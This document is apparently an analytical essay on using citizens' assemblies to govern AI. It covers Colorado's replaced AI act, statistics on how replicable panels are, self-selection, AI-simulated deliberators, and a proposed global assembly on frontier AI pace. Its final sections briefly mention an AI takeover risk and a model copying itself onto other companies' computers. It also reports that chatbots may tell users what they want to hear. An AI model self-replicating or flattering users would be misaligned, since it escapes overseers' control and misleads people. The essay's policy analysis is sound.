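
A consultation can also go out of date because the law changes, even if the technology and the participants' opinions do not. Stanford's October 2025 poll asked about the proposals in Colorado's 2024 AI act, which the state replaced seven months after the poll.

The act's future was already uncertain when participants met. It covered AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job or a loan, and businesses had objected to it from the start. Government Technology's *Colorado AI Group Reveals Its Approved Policy Guidelines* reports that the legislature had postponed it from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Legislators voted for the delay in a special session in August 2025, after two competing attempts to rewrite the act failed.

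In the same month as the poll, Governor Jared Polis called together a working group of business, education and consumer representatives. The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* describes five months of private meetings in which companies and their trade groups often disagreed with campaigners for workers and civil rights. On 17 March 2026 the governor announced that the group had unanimously agreed on a replacement.

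On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the 2024 act (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Legislators introduced the replacement on 1 May and passed it through both chambers by 9 May (FastDemocracy bill history, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). The governor signed it on 14 May, so the 2024 act never took effect. The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026).

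The new law is narrower. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which was central to the old act. It relies more on informing people. Companies must give notice when they use automated technology for an important decision, and must explain an unfavourable result within 30 days. People can correct wrong information about themselves and sometimes get a human to review the decision. EPIC, an American privacy group, objects that many organisations are exempt and that individuals can't sue.

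Some opinions from October 2025 are still useful. If participants wanted companies to prevent discrimination, legislators could take that as a reason to restore that duty. Opinions on how the old act divided responsibility between the companies that build AI and those that use it are less useful, because the new law divides liability by each company's share of the fault.

Participants also couldn't consider some of the compromises that came later. In March, the working group published a proposal for human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a limit that could matter a great deal to someone who has lost a job or a home. The poll can't show whether a person who supported a right to human review in October would accept that limit or think it defeats the purpose.

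The law changed because of objections from business, pressure from the federal government and a lawsuit, and AI itself had little to do with it. A panel that had predicted the next two years of AI perfectly would have had the same problem. When legislators delete a clause, a panel's opinion on the wording loses most of its value, but the panel's reasons, such as "people need a way to correct a wrong decision", can still help them judge the replacement.

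Eight weeks passed between the announcement of the working group's proposal and the governor's signature. Two weeks in May would have been too short to recruit a new panel, but Stanford could have used the eight weeks to invite the October participants back for a one-day online session to compare the two versions. They already knew the subject, so the briefing would only have needed to cover the changes.

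### Keeping conclusions up to date

Bringing the original participants back is probably the most informative remedy, because it can show why their conclusions have changed. Organisers would repeat the old questionnaire as soon as people return, then brief them on what is new, let them discuss it and ask the questions again. Suppose support for a rule was 70% at the end of the first event, 62% when participants returned and 45% after the new briefing and discussion. Then 8 points of the fall happened between the two events and 17 during the second.

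The separation isn't perfect, because people also learn new facts from the news while they are at home. Some participants also won't return, since a weekend is a bigger commitment than a questionnaire, and those who do may be the most interested in AI. Organisers could invite some new people as well, which would also show whether the returning members were just defending their earlier decision.

A standing panel avoids the delay of gathering people again. The German-speaking part of Belgium has had a permanent citizens' council since 2019. Its members serve for 18 months, choose topics for separate assemblies and check what politicians do with the recommendations. The University of Edinburgh has proposed a similar body for AI in the UK. Such a body could respond to a new bill within weeks because its members would already know the basics.

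Members of a standing panel, however, gradually become insiders. After a year of briefings from the same officials and companies, they may know a lot about AI but think less like the people they were supposed to represent. Rotation helps. If a panel of 60 replaced 20 members every six months, nobody would serve for more than 18 months, and 40 people would always have some experience. The panel would still need regular work to justify its cost, so it suits a national regulator that makes several AI decisions a year better than a county that writes one policy.

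Expiry dates put the burden on legislators, because a rule with an expiry date lapses unless they renew it. *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a modest example in Colorado's new law. A company that breaks the rules gets 60 days to fix the violation, unless it was deliberate or repeated, but this grace period expires on 1 January 2030.

An expiry date is riskier when it applies to the protection itself. Opponents could then end a rule by blocking its renewal, without having to win a vote to repeal it. This is a realistic danger, since Colorado's legislators spent two years failing to agree on how to amend their AI act. It would be safer to let a specific number expire while the general duty stays in force, or to require a review by a set date without ending the rule automatically.

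Frequent changes also make compliance harder. Colorado's attorney general was still holding hearings on draft rules in late October 2026, about two months before the new law was due to take effect. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The Chamber has an obvious interest in delay, but companies do need time to change their systems. If an error limit changed every six months, many companies would still be adapting to one limit when the next took effect.

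To avoid changing a rule for no reason, the panel can list the facts that its conclusion depends on, and the regulator can review the question when one of them changes. For the approval of agents' actions, members might ask for a review if users open the details of fewer than half of the requests they approve. For an error limit, they might ask for one if the staff's own error rate moves by more than three percentage points. This takes little effort and uses the panel's own reasoning, but someone has to collect the figures, and a company may be reluctant to publish how rarely its customers read what they approve.

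Nobody can list every important fact in advance. A participant in 2023 who was happy with a delete button would have had little reason to note that chatbots only produced text. A list of conditions therefore also needs a fixed date, perhaps two years away, when some of the original members meet again even if nothing on the list has changed.

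## Would another panel reach the same conclusions?

Suppose that 55% of the public would support a rule on AI if everyone had time to study it. An organiser draws two panels of 40 from that public by a perfect lottery and gives both the same briefing and witnesses. The panels will still reach different verdicts about 43% of the time, only because the lottery picked different people.

A panel of 40 has a majority for the rule if at least 21 members support it. If each member has a 55% chance of being a supporter, the probability of a majority is

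P(X ≥ 21) = Σ C(40, k) × 0.55^k × 0.45^(40−k) ≈ 0.684,

where k runs from 21 to 40 and C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 40. The panels disagree when one has a majority and the other doesn't (a 20–20 tie counts as no majority):

2 × 0.684 × 0.316 ≈ 0.43.

With 400 people in each panel, the chance of a majority rises to about 0.975, and the panels disagree only about 5% of the time. Few panels are that large. *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies* (Spada and Peixoto, 2025) reports that the median mini-public in the OECD's database has 40 participants.

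The calculation assumes that everyone the lottery picks takes part, that members decide independently, and that both events run the same way. The first two assumptions are false for real panels, so the true uncertainty is usually larger. Quotas can reduce it a little. For example, if young people support the rule much more than old people do, fixing the number of each removes some of the chance variation between panels.

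### What an 80% rule changes

Many assemblies, including the one in Snohomish County, pass a recommendation only with 80% approval. In *How representative is it really?*, Spada and Peixoto report a practitioner's argument that this threshold eases the worry about small samples. The same formula can be used to calculate how much it helps.

| Informed support in the public | Rule | Panel of 40 passes it | Two panels of 40 differ | Panel of 400 passes it | Two panels of 400 differ |
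|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | Simple majority | 68% | 43% | 97% | 5% |
| 55% | 80% approval | Under 0.1% | 0.2% | Almost never | Almost never |
| 75% | 80% approval | 30% | 42% | 1% | 2% |
| 80% | 80% approval | 59% | 48% | 53% | 50% |

The rule makes false approvals very unlikely. If the public were evenly split, a panel of 40 would reach the necessary 32 votes only about once in 11,000 times. A legislator can therefore be fairly confident that a recommendation backed by 80% of the panel would have a majority in an informed public, provided the panel resembles that public.

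A failed vote is much weaker evidence of what another panel would decide. The Snohomish proposal that AI should never replace a whole department won 23 of 29 votes, one too few to pass. If 79% of residents would support it after the same three weekends, a fresh panel of 29 would pass it about 41% of the time. Larger panels don't make the outcome more predictable when support is exactly at the threshold, as the last row of the table shows. Publishing the vote count is more useful than announcing only that a proposal passed or failed.

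### People in the same group are not independent

Members of a small group hear the same anecdotes, the same mistakes and the same persuasive member, so their final opinions tend to be similar. Ten people from one group therefore provide less information than ten people from ten different groups.

Statisticians measure this resemblance with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of all the variation in opinion that lies between groups. For groups of m people, it multiplies the variance of the overall result by

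1 + (m − 1)ρ.

In a deliberative poll of 400 people in groups of ten, a correlation of ρ = 0.1 between the opinions of people in the same group makes the variance 1.9 times as large as it would be if their opinions were independent. The poll is then about as precise as one with 210 independent people. If informed support is 55%, the margin of error grows from 4.9 to 6.7 percentage points, and the chance that two such polls would find different majorities rises from 5% to 14%.

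Researchers can estimate ρ in a poll with 40 small groups by comparing the groups. An assembly is harder to assess because all its members hear the same witnesses and work on the same text, which makes the whole assembly a single group. Spada and Peixoto compare an assembly to one treatment group in a medical trial that treats whole groups of people. Averaging the results of several separate panels evens out the peculiarities of each event, such as an unusually charming witness, but adding members to one panel doesn't.

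Suppose such peculiarities shift a panel's support with a standard deviation of 5 points. If informed support is 55%, two panels of 400 would then reach opposite majorities about 30% of the time, and two panels of a million would do so about 27% of the time. If the organiser instead split each group of 400 into five separate panels of 80 and averaged their results, the two averages would fall on opposite sides of 50% about 13% of the time.

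Nobody knows the right figure for panels on AI, but results from deliberative polls offer some reassurance about small groups. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues examined 2,601 group-issue pairs from 21 polls to see whether group members converged on one view, moved to an extreme, or moved towards the opinions of their male, richer or better-educated members. None of these patterns was strong or routine. Members became very slightly more alike, and groups moved slightly away from both the extremes and the views of advantaged members.

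Fishkin, who invented the method, is one of the researchers behind this evidence, but the number of groups is impressive. The evidence addresses a slightly different question, however, because a whole group can move 5 points in the same direction without its members becoming more alike or more extreme. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* (Esterling, Fung and Lee, 2019) develops a way to measure persuasion within small groups and applies it to a large randomised deliberation. Organisers of AI polls could use such methods to report how much a participant's opinion depended on who else was in the group.

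### Who accepts the invitation?

Most people who are invited don't accept. Spada and Peixoto found a median acceptance rate of 4% among the 343 cases with usable figures, and nine in ten cases were below 11%. The figures aren't fully comparable because acceptance can be counted at different stages. For Britain's 2017 assembly on Brexit, organisers contacted 5,000 people, of whom 2,742 expressed interest and 1,155 agreed to enter the pool, so the rate could be 55% or 23% depending on which group is counted.

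Some people also drop out after being selected. Germann reports in *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs* that 3% of those invited to Belgium's G1000 assembly accepted, and 70% of those selected turned up. In the Dutch Civic Forum, the figures were 8% and 52%. People refuse for many reasons, including lack of time, dislike of public meetings, and a belief that politicians will ignore the result. The refusals matter if these reasons are related to people's views on the subject.

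Suppose that 30% of the public is enthusiastic about AI, and that 8% of enthusiasts accept an invitation, compared with 4% of everyone else. Enthusiasts then make up 46% of the volunteers. Suppose also that 70% of enthusiasts and 40% of the rest would support a measure after deliberating. If everyone deliberated, 49% of the public would support the measure, compared with 54% of the volunteers. Two panels of 400 drawn from those volunteers would both approve it about 87% of the time, even though a majority of the public would not support it after deliberating.

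Self-selection can therefore make results look more replicable than they are. Comparing the first panel with a second one recruited in the same way shows how much results vary by chance, but it doesn't reveal the self-selection bias because both panels share it.

Differences of this size are realistic. Germann notes that studies have commonly found mini-publics differing from the population by 5 to 20 percentage points on the traits measured. In Luxembourg's 2022 climate assembly, 43% of members found politics very interesting, compared with 24% of the population, and 80% were satisfied with the government, compared with 60%. About 77% of members put protecting the environment ahead of jobs and economic opportunities, while 51% of the population put the economy first. A panel on AI could be just as skewed, and organisers can't tell in which direction unless they ask members about their attitudes.

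### Quotas for opinions

Organisers often hope that quotas for age, education and similar traits will also balance opinions. Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, tested this with 1,151 UK survey respondents. They repeatedly drew panels of 40 under different quotas, then compared each panel's concern about climate change with that of all 1,151. The table converts their measure of error into the average number of panel members who would have to be replaced for a perfect match.

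| Quotas used | Seats out of 40 that would have to change |
|---|---|
| None | 3.8 |
| Seven demographic and geographic traits | 3.8 |
| The same seven and political party | 3.6 |
| The same eight and climate concern | 1.4 |

The demographic quotas did not reduce the error in climate concern, and the party quota reduced it very little, even though party and concern were moderately related. A quota for climate concern itself removed most of the error. The test doesn't measure self-selection, because the respondents weren't volunteers for a real assembly, but it does show that demographic quotas are a poor way to correct for it.

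The remedy is to ask people about the subject when they apply, then choose a panel whose answers match those in a survey of the whole population. A long-running British panel on energy demand, described in *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies* (2026), had quotas for climate concern and political views. The organisers of the 2019 British juries did something similar with views on automated decisions. A panel on AI could ask applicants whether AI will do more good than harm and how closely they follow the subject. The second question would identify people who are neutral about AI but unusual in reading about it every day.

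*Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) presents a more refined method, an algorithm that gives people from reluctant groups a better chance of selection. Everyone in the population then has a nearly equal chance, and the panel still meets its quotas. The algorithm needs an estimate of how likely each volunteer was to take part, which the researchers obtained by comparing data on a real panel with public survey data. If people volunteer because they are interested in AI, and neither dataset measures that interest, the algorithm can't correct for it.

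Recruiting from online panels adds more self-selection. The people Meta invited to its 2023 forum had already signed up to answer YouGov's surveys, so they were presumably more comfortable with computers than average, which matters when the subject is chatbots. A pollster can partly correct for this by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, but an assembly has no accepted way to do so because its members expect each vote to count equally.

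### Parallel panels

The best test of replicability would be to recruit one large representative sample, split it at random into several panels, and keep the panels apart. Spada and Peixoto knew of no one who had done this. The existing comparisons are less complete, but some are informative.

The 2002 deliberative poll in New Haven is the closest to a clean repetition. Two randomly chosen halves of its 132 participants discussed sharing tax revenue in different sessions, and their views shifted by almost the same amount. With so few people, such a close match involved some luck, but it is good evidence that the shift didn't depend on who was in each half. Both halves had the same briefing and organiser and met on the same weekend, so the result doesn't show whether an event run by someone else would have produced the same shift.

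In 2019, two separate British juries on AI voted similarly on three of their four scenarios but differed on recruitment. Jurors agreed where one consideration clearly dominated, such as saving lives after a stroke, and split where several reasonable considerations competed. Two juries are too few to establish a rule, but organisers could reasonably expect answers to vary more between panels on the questions people find hardest.

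International comparisons are more common. Leruth and Tortola put the same questions about the role of experts in the pandemic to citizens' juries in France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Poland, and to a transnational jury. Meta's chatbot forum used the same proposals in four countries. Agreement across such panels is strong evidence that a conclusion doesn't depend on one group of people, but disagreement is much harder to interpret. If a Polish jury trusts experts less than a Dutch one, the cause may be Polish politics, the translation, the facilitator or chance. Two juries in each country would help to separate national differences from the other causes.

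Five deliberative polls are easy to average because everyone rates the same proposals, but five assemblies that write their own recommendations might produce lists with hardly a sentence in common. Spada and Peixoto warn that combining such lists fairly would be difficult. One solution is for each assembly to vote on the others' recommendations after finishing its own. If a second panel of Snohomish residents did this with the first panel's 35 recommendations, the county could learn which ones still passed and which ideas the second panel had thought of independently.

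A cheaper version is to count how often separate small groups have the same idea. At the University of Turku, 86 student groups each wrote three recommendations on AI, without a joint text. If 60 of them had independently asked for clear guidelines, that would be better evidence of replicability than a unanimous vote in one room. Some groups had help from AI agents, so they should be counted separately.

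### DeliberationBench

A second panel costs about as much as the first, so organizers might look to AI for a substitute. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, compared the effects of talking to an AI model with those of deliberating with other people. They took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls, including Meta's 2023 forum, and recruited 4,088 Americans online. Each person rated the proposals on one topic, chatted with one of six models, and rated the proposals again. Three quarters were assigned to discuss the topic, while a control group talked about travel.

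The conversations lasted about ten minutes on average. Proposals that had gained more support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain more after the conversations. This relationship was statistically significant for questions on American politics (p = 0.02) and on chatbots (p = 0.01), and there was no sign of it in the control group. The six models had very similar effects.

It is a striking result for ten minutes' work, and it suggests that some of what moves opinion in a deliberative poll is information that a chatbot can also provide. But a correlation describes a pattern across proposals and doesn't show that any particular conclusion would be the same. Take three invented proposals:

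| Proposal | Shift in the deliberative poll | Shift after talking to a model |
|---|---|---|
| A | +12 points | +4 points |
| B | +6 points | −2 points |
| C | +2 points | −6 points |

The correlation between the two columns is perfect, yet the poll and the chats moved in opposite directions on two of the three proposals. If B had started at 48%, it would have ended with a majority in the poll but not in the chats. A low p-value would show that the relationship is unlikely to be a coincidence, but not that it is close enough to predict a vote.

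Opinions on the same proposals became less varied after the deliberative polls and more varied after the chats, although the increase did not differ significantly from the control group's. The gap between Republicans and Democrats narrowed by 0.31 points on a 10-point scale in the polls and hardly changed in the chats. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may give users the answers they want, which people with opposing views are less likely to do. A panel has to find wording that all its members can accept, so a legislator who relied on chats instead would lose the part of deliberation that brings opinions closer together.

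Hewitt and colleagues designed the benchmark to judge whether AI influences people in a healthy way, using deliberative polls as the standard. Because they took the polls' results as given, citing the benchmark as proof that the polls were right would be circular. If a poll's briefing left out an important argument that the models also tend to leave out, the two sets of shifts could match because of that shared omission.

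### Simulated participants

It would be cheaper to replace the real people used in DeliberationBench with AI agents, each instructed to act as a person of a certain age, occupation and political outlook. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* against a 2017 deliberative poll in which South Koreans considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. For each of six models, they created 498 agents from the records of real survey respondents and had them read summaries of both sides' arguments and debate in groups of six.

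| Support for resuming construction, among those taking a side | Real panel | Simulated panels |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 57% | 29% to 89%, depending on the model |
| After the information stage | 59% | 34% to 63% |
| After discussion | 59% | 31% to 49% |

All six simulated panels ended with a majority for halting construction, the opposite of the real panel's verdict, even though the models gave the correct outcome when asked about it directly. The simulation was less thorough than the real event, which lasted three days and included expert presentations, but that can't explain why most of the models got the starting opinions wrong.

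Agents in the debates replied to one another, gave reasons for both sides and often changed their minds. But when Jang and colleagues prevented agents in a separate set of simulated debates from seeing what the others had written, the groups still reached nearly the same positions, so much of the apparent persuasion did not require discussion.

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that interview someone and then argue for that person's preferences in a group. In 5,947 simulated deliberations, agents representing invented people divided a budget among four priorities, such as limits on government surveillance and personal ownership of data. An agent pulled the final budget closer to its person's wishes if it wrote longer messages, cooperated less, spoke later or ran on a particular model. An organiser could therefore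 get a different result even if the public's preferences stayed the same.

The researchers also tried the system with 746 Americans. On a 10-point scale, participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 when they joined a discussion with AI agents themselves, 6.9 when an agent spoke for them, and 6.1 when a single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. These ratings show that many people would accept such a representative, which could be useful when they have no time to attend. They don't show that the agents would reach the same budget as a human panel, because people didn't deliberate with one another in any of the three versions. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify human participation, not to replace it.

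Running a simulation thousands of times doesn't solve the problem, because the runs share the same model and its tendencies. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) found that on a public platform where AI agents deliberate for their users, opinions the agents wrote on their own resembled one another more than those based on an interview about the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 such opinions began with the same four words. The formula for small groups also applies to repeated runs. If the correlation between runs were 0.3, then 1,000 runs would provide information only about the model, and only about as much as three independent runs would.

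Simulations are better for preparing a panel than for repeating one. Organisers could use them to find arguments missing from a briefing or questions that simulated participants interpret in different ways, then check the findings with a few real people. Anyone who believes that a simulation can also predict a panel's conclusions should publish its prediction before the panel meets. Correct predictions on several new questions would be much stronger evidence than a correlation with polls whose results are already public.

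## Can citizens judge catastrophic and frontier AI risk?

Specialists who worry about an AI catastrophe usually fear that people could lose control of a very capable system, or that someone could use one to kill on a large scale, for example by making a new disease. No mini-public with published results appears to have had either risk as its main subject, or to have decided how fast companies should develop frontier AI.

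A few panels came close to judging catastrophic or frontier AI risk. The Swiss assembly called for limits on AI's autonomy in its preamble, the small group at the UK's 2023 summit events asked for international governance, and the Belgian panel held a session on military AI. None said how much risk they would accept or what they would give up to reduce it.

Ordinary polls have covered the pace of AI more directly. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls in which 55% to 77% of American adults said that AI is moving too fast or should slow down. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction to allow time for safeguards. Some of those respondents may have objected only to a data centre near them, and the pollsters did not brief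 people on the downsides of a pause.

The nearest precedents are probably the panels on nuclear power. The South Korean panel favoured resuming construction of two reactors, and the South Australian jury rejected a nuclear waste storage facility. Lay people can evidently reach a clear answer about a technology that might cause a disaster. But those panels could draw on decades of nuclear accident records, and no such records exist for AI systems more capable than today's.

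### Landemore and Tang's proposal

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents all of humanity. Hélène Landemore is a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang was Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs. They published the proposal on 23 September, eleven days after Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and both men promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have.

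Landemore and Tang argue that AI companies can't slow down just by agreeing to. American companies and officials say that China would win if American companies slowed down, and the US and Chinese governments each fear that the other would exploit any restraint. Landemore and Tang think this is a stag hunt, named after a parable of Rousseau's, rather than the prisoner's dilemma that many people describe, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In the parable, hunters can bring down a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any of them could catch a hare alone, but it is a much smaller meal, and a hunter settles for it only after losing faith in the others. The stag is a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

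Some invented payoffs for one government show how this works:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 6 | 4 |

If p is the probability that the rival slows down, slowing down is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 6p + 4(1 − p). Slowing down is better when p is above 50%, so nobody has to force this government to slow down if it thinks its rival probably will.

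Landemore and Tang say that such confidence requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. The outside evaluators could supply some of the verification. But the companies engage them and set the risk thresholds they apply, so a rival company has little reason to trust their verdict, and a rival government has even less. The witness would instead be an assembly independent of AI companies and governments.

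### Is the race a stag hunt?

The argument depends on the 6 in the table, the value of racing while the rival slows down. That value makes the game a stag hunt, which a trusted witness can solve. If it were 12, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Racing would then be the better choice at every value of p, and even a trusted witness's proof that the rival had slowed down wouldn't change that.

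President Trump talks as if the number were high. In September he rejected calls for a slowdown, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Hendrix. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports that Trump said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology. Leaders exaggerate when they expect to negotiate, so these remarks don't prove what his government would do if China offered a deal it could check. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that only distrust keeps the two countries racing.

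Landemore and Tang answer that a lead is worth little if it might ruin everyone, including the leader. That is true if the danger is large. A government that puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% may well see a stag hunt, while one that puts it at 0.1% sees a prize with very little risk. The proposal therefore assumes that the danger is large, which is the factual question experts disagree on most, and an assembly can't make a government accept that assumption.

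If racing alone were worth 12 points, a penalty of more than 2 would turn the race back into a stag hunt. Landemore has suggested that countries that refuse to take part be excluded from joint safety research and favourable chip supply arrangements. That might work, but governments and chip makers would have to impose the penalties.

Every hunter also has to stay, so being fairly sure of each rival isn't enough when there are several. Suppose six companies agree to slow down, and each independently has a 90% chance of keeping its word. Each company can then be only 59% sure that all five others will. If the chance is 85% each, that figure falls to 44%, and under the payoffs in the table the company should race.

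### Would a lay panel reassure a rival?

A government that suspects its rival of running a secret project wants to know what is happening inside the rival's data centres. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that the rival is keeping to a slowdown. A panel that sees only what it is allowed to see would find no violation perhaps 95% of the time if the rival was keeping its word, and 90% of the time if the rival was cheating. After a clean report, the government's confidence should rise to

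0.6 × 0.95 / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.90) ≈ 0.61.

Inspectors with free access to data centres might miss a secret project only 20% of the time. A clean report from them would raise confidence that no such project exists to about 88%. Even an honest panel could add almost no confidence, because its members can vouch only for what they have seen.

Giving the panel secrets would create other problems. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* notes that the American government has classified intelligence that no private company can match. Washington would be very unlikely to share that intelligence with a panel that included Chinese citizens, and Beijing would be just as reluctant to share its own. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that sharing the details needed for a technical diagnosis could create information hazards,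 meaning knowledge that some people could use to cause harm.

An assembly would be more useful as the employer of the inspectors, who would reassure the rival. It could set the risk thresholds, approve the choice of inspectors and protect their independence by making sure that no company could dismiss them for an unwelcome finding. That would answer Landemore and Tang's complaint about the present evaluators without requiring assembly members to read computer code.

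The American and Chinese governments would first have to accept the assembly. If 200 seats were allocated by world population, China would have about 34 and the United States about eight, which Congress might find hard to accept. American officials might also doubt that Chinese members could safely contradict their government. Giving Americans extra seats would address the first concern but make the assembly less representative of the world's population.

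A slowdown in AI development might last for years, while most assemblies last for months. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises research on AI and democracy for concentrating on sortition and deliberation instead of on publics that endure. The criticism has some force here, because a panel that has disbanded can't check whether companies keep their promises. Monitoring a slowdown would require a standing body with rotating members.

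### Faster and looser designs

Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, had made an earlier case for involving citizens chosen by lot. Landemore would still prefer in-person deliberation in as many countries as possible, followed by a global assembly, but doubts that there is time. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026) therefore sets out a process with three stages:

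- AI companies use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do and never do, then combine the answers into a draft within months.
- People discuss and correct the draft in online groups run by AI facilitators.
- National and local assemblies take up the main issues, with referendums where possible, and a global assembly convened by the UN approves, changes or replaces the text.

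The result would be a constitution for AI that no court could enforce, like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Governments and campaigners could cite it, and over decades it might gain authority.

Some evidence suggests that the first two stages are practical. Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 of its users in 159 countries within a week in 2025, and Meta's 2022 forum on bullying in virtual reality brought almost 6,500 people from 32 countries into small online groups. But scale doesn't make the participants representative, and Landemore accepts that the first draft would have limited legitimacy. She also cites a comparison by The Economist in which AI models' values were often more extreme than those of the average person in the 88 countries surveyed, so a model that combined the answers could distort them.

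The first stage seems particularly unsuitable for deciding the pace of frontier AI because the companies whose pace is in dispute would ask the questions and write up the answers. The assembly Landemore and Tang proposed a month later gets its value from being independent of those companies. An outside body could reduce the conflict of interest by writing the questions and publishing the anonymous answers, but the companies would still control the software.

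The Citizens' Track is a more modest plan to give existing and future assemblies a route into international meetings. Davies, Field Reid and colleagues (2026), in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, ask the leaders of those meetings to create "docking points", where officials would have to hear and respond to evidence from public deliberation around the world. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) describes the plan's three parts: commitments from global institutions, community assemblies, and the docking points that connect them.

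The campaign published its plan on 6 July 2026, as the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva. More than 3,000 people attended the dialogue, including delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* records that the campaigners took part in a related day of meetings. They have since sent recommendations for the next dialogue and begun designing a toolkit for community assemblies, according to their website, Citizens' Track on AI.

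This design could start small and include countries that have no AI companies. Its weakness for frontier risk is that local groups will mostly discuss what affects them locally. If 50 assemblies answer 50 different questions, a UN official will learn about people's concerns but not whether they would accept a 1% chance of catastrophe. The campaign could fix this by asking every assembly to spend an hour on one shared question.

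Connected by Data's 2024 report on global deliberation offered options including an independent global assembly, dialogues across many countries, and a citizens' review of AI summits and scientific reports. The review may suit catastrophic risk best, because scientists would already have set out the evidence and their disagreements, and citizens would only have to say what should be done in response.

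More ambitious plans would give lay people continuing power. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, a blog post, proposes parallel juries on subjects such as safety and the economy, and another jury to resolve conflicts between them. One Project's *How to Make AI* combines a Global AI Assembly with public ownership stakes in powerful AI companies. A jury that reviewed the safety of individual models would face the same problem as the lay witness, because it would depend on specialists to explain test results.

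All of these plans are slow compared with AI. In March 2025, Patel and Wilson wrote in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that a global assembly was being set up, with climate as its first subject. A year later, Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026) mentioned that a global assembly on climate and food had just finished its transnational sessions. Kornbluh reports that Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, has warned of "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover within six to twelve months. If he is right, an assembly begun today would probably report too late.

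### Which decisions suit a lay panel?

Altman recently said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice, which depends more on values than on technical knowledge. OpenAI's own blueprint holds that democratic processes, not any single company, should decide the pace of AI.

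A lay panel is well suited to deciding how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it. A catastrophe could kill people who have never used AI, in countries that earn nothing from it, while most of the profits would go to a few companies' shareholders. Members might accept a small risk in return for cheaper medicine but not for better advertising. They can also say whether a company, a regulator or an international body should make the final decision.

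Citizens are badly placed to judge how likely a catastrophe is, or whether a laboratory test has revealed a dangerous ability. The Effective Altruism Forum essay also points out that emergencies require a fast response. If a model is copying itself onto other companies' computers, there is no time to convene a panel of 100 people. But a panel can decide beforehand who may order a shutdown and how much evidence that person needs.

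Values and facts can't be completely separated. People can't say how much risk they would accept without some idea of what they would gain, and specialists disagree about the benefits too. People also struggle to tell very small probabilities apart. Organisers can help by describing 0.1% and 10% as one chance in 1,000 and one in ten, and by asking the question more than once with different numbers.

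### One panel, two estimates

Suppose a company wants to release a model far more capable than any before it. One expert tells a panel that the release has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe that kills 10 million people. Another puts the chance at 10%. The panel considers three measures that would make a catastrophe less likely but would also cause deaths by delaying medical advances.

| Measure | Reduction in the chance | Deaths caused by delay | Average lives saved if 0.1% is right | Average lives saved if 10% is right | Saves more than it costs if the chance is above |
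|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections during release | A tenth | 500 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.05% |
| A year of outside testing first | Half | 20,000 | 5,000 | 500,000 | 0.4% |
| A ten-year ban | Nine tenths | 2 million | 9,000 | 900,000 | 22% |

The experts' estimates differ by a factor of 100, but with these invented figures the difference matters for only one measure. Inspections are worthwhile under both estimates and the ban under neither, so the panel could vote on those two without deciding which estimate to believe.

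The panel could recommend that the company be required to complete the year of testing unless an independent body finds that the chance of catastrophe is below 0.4%. Both experts could accept this as a fair statement of what the panel wants, though they would expect different results. The panel would also not need to revise the recommendation as new evidence came in. If the second expert came down from 10% to 3%, nothing would change, and if both eventually settled on 0.2%, the company could go ahead without the tests.

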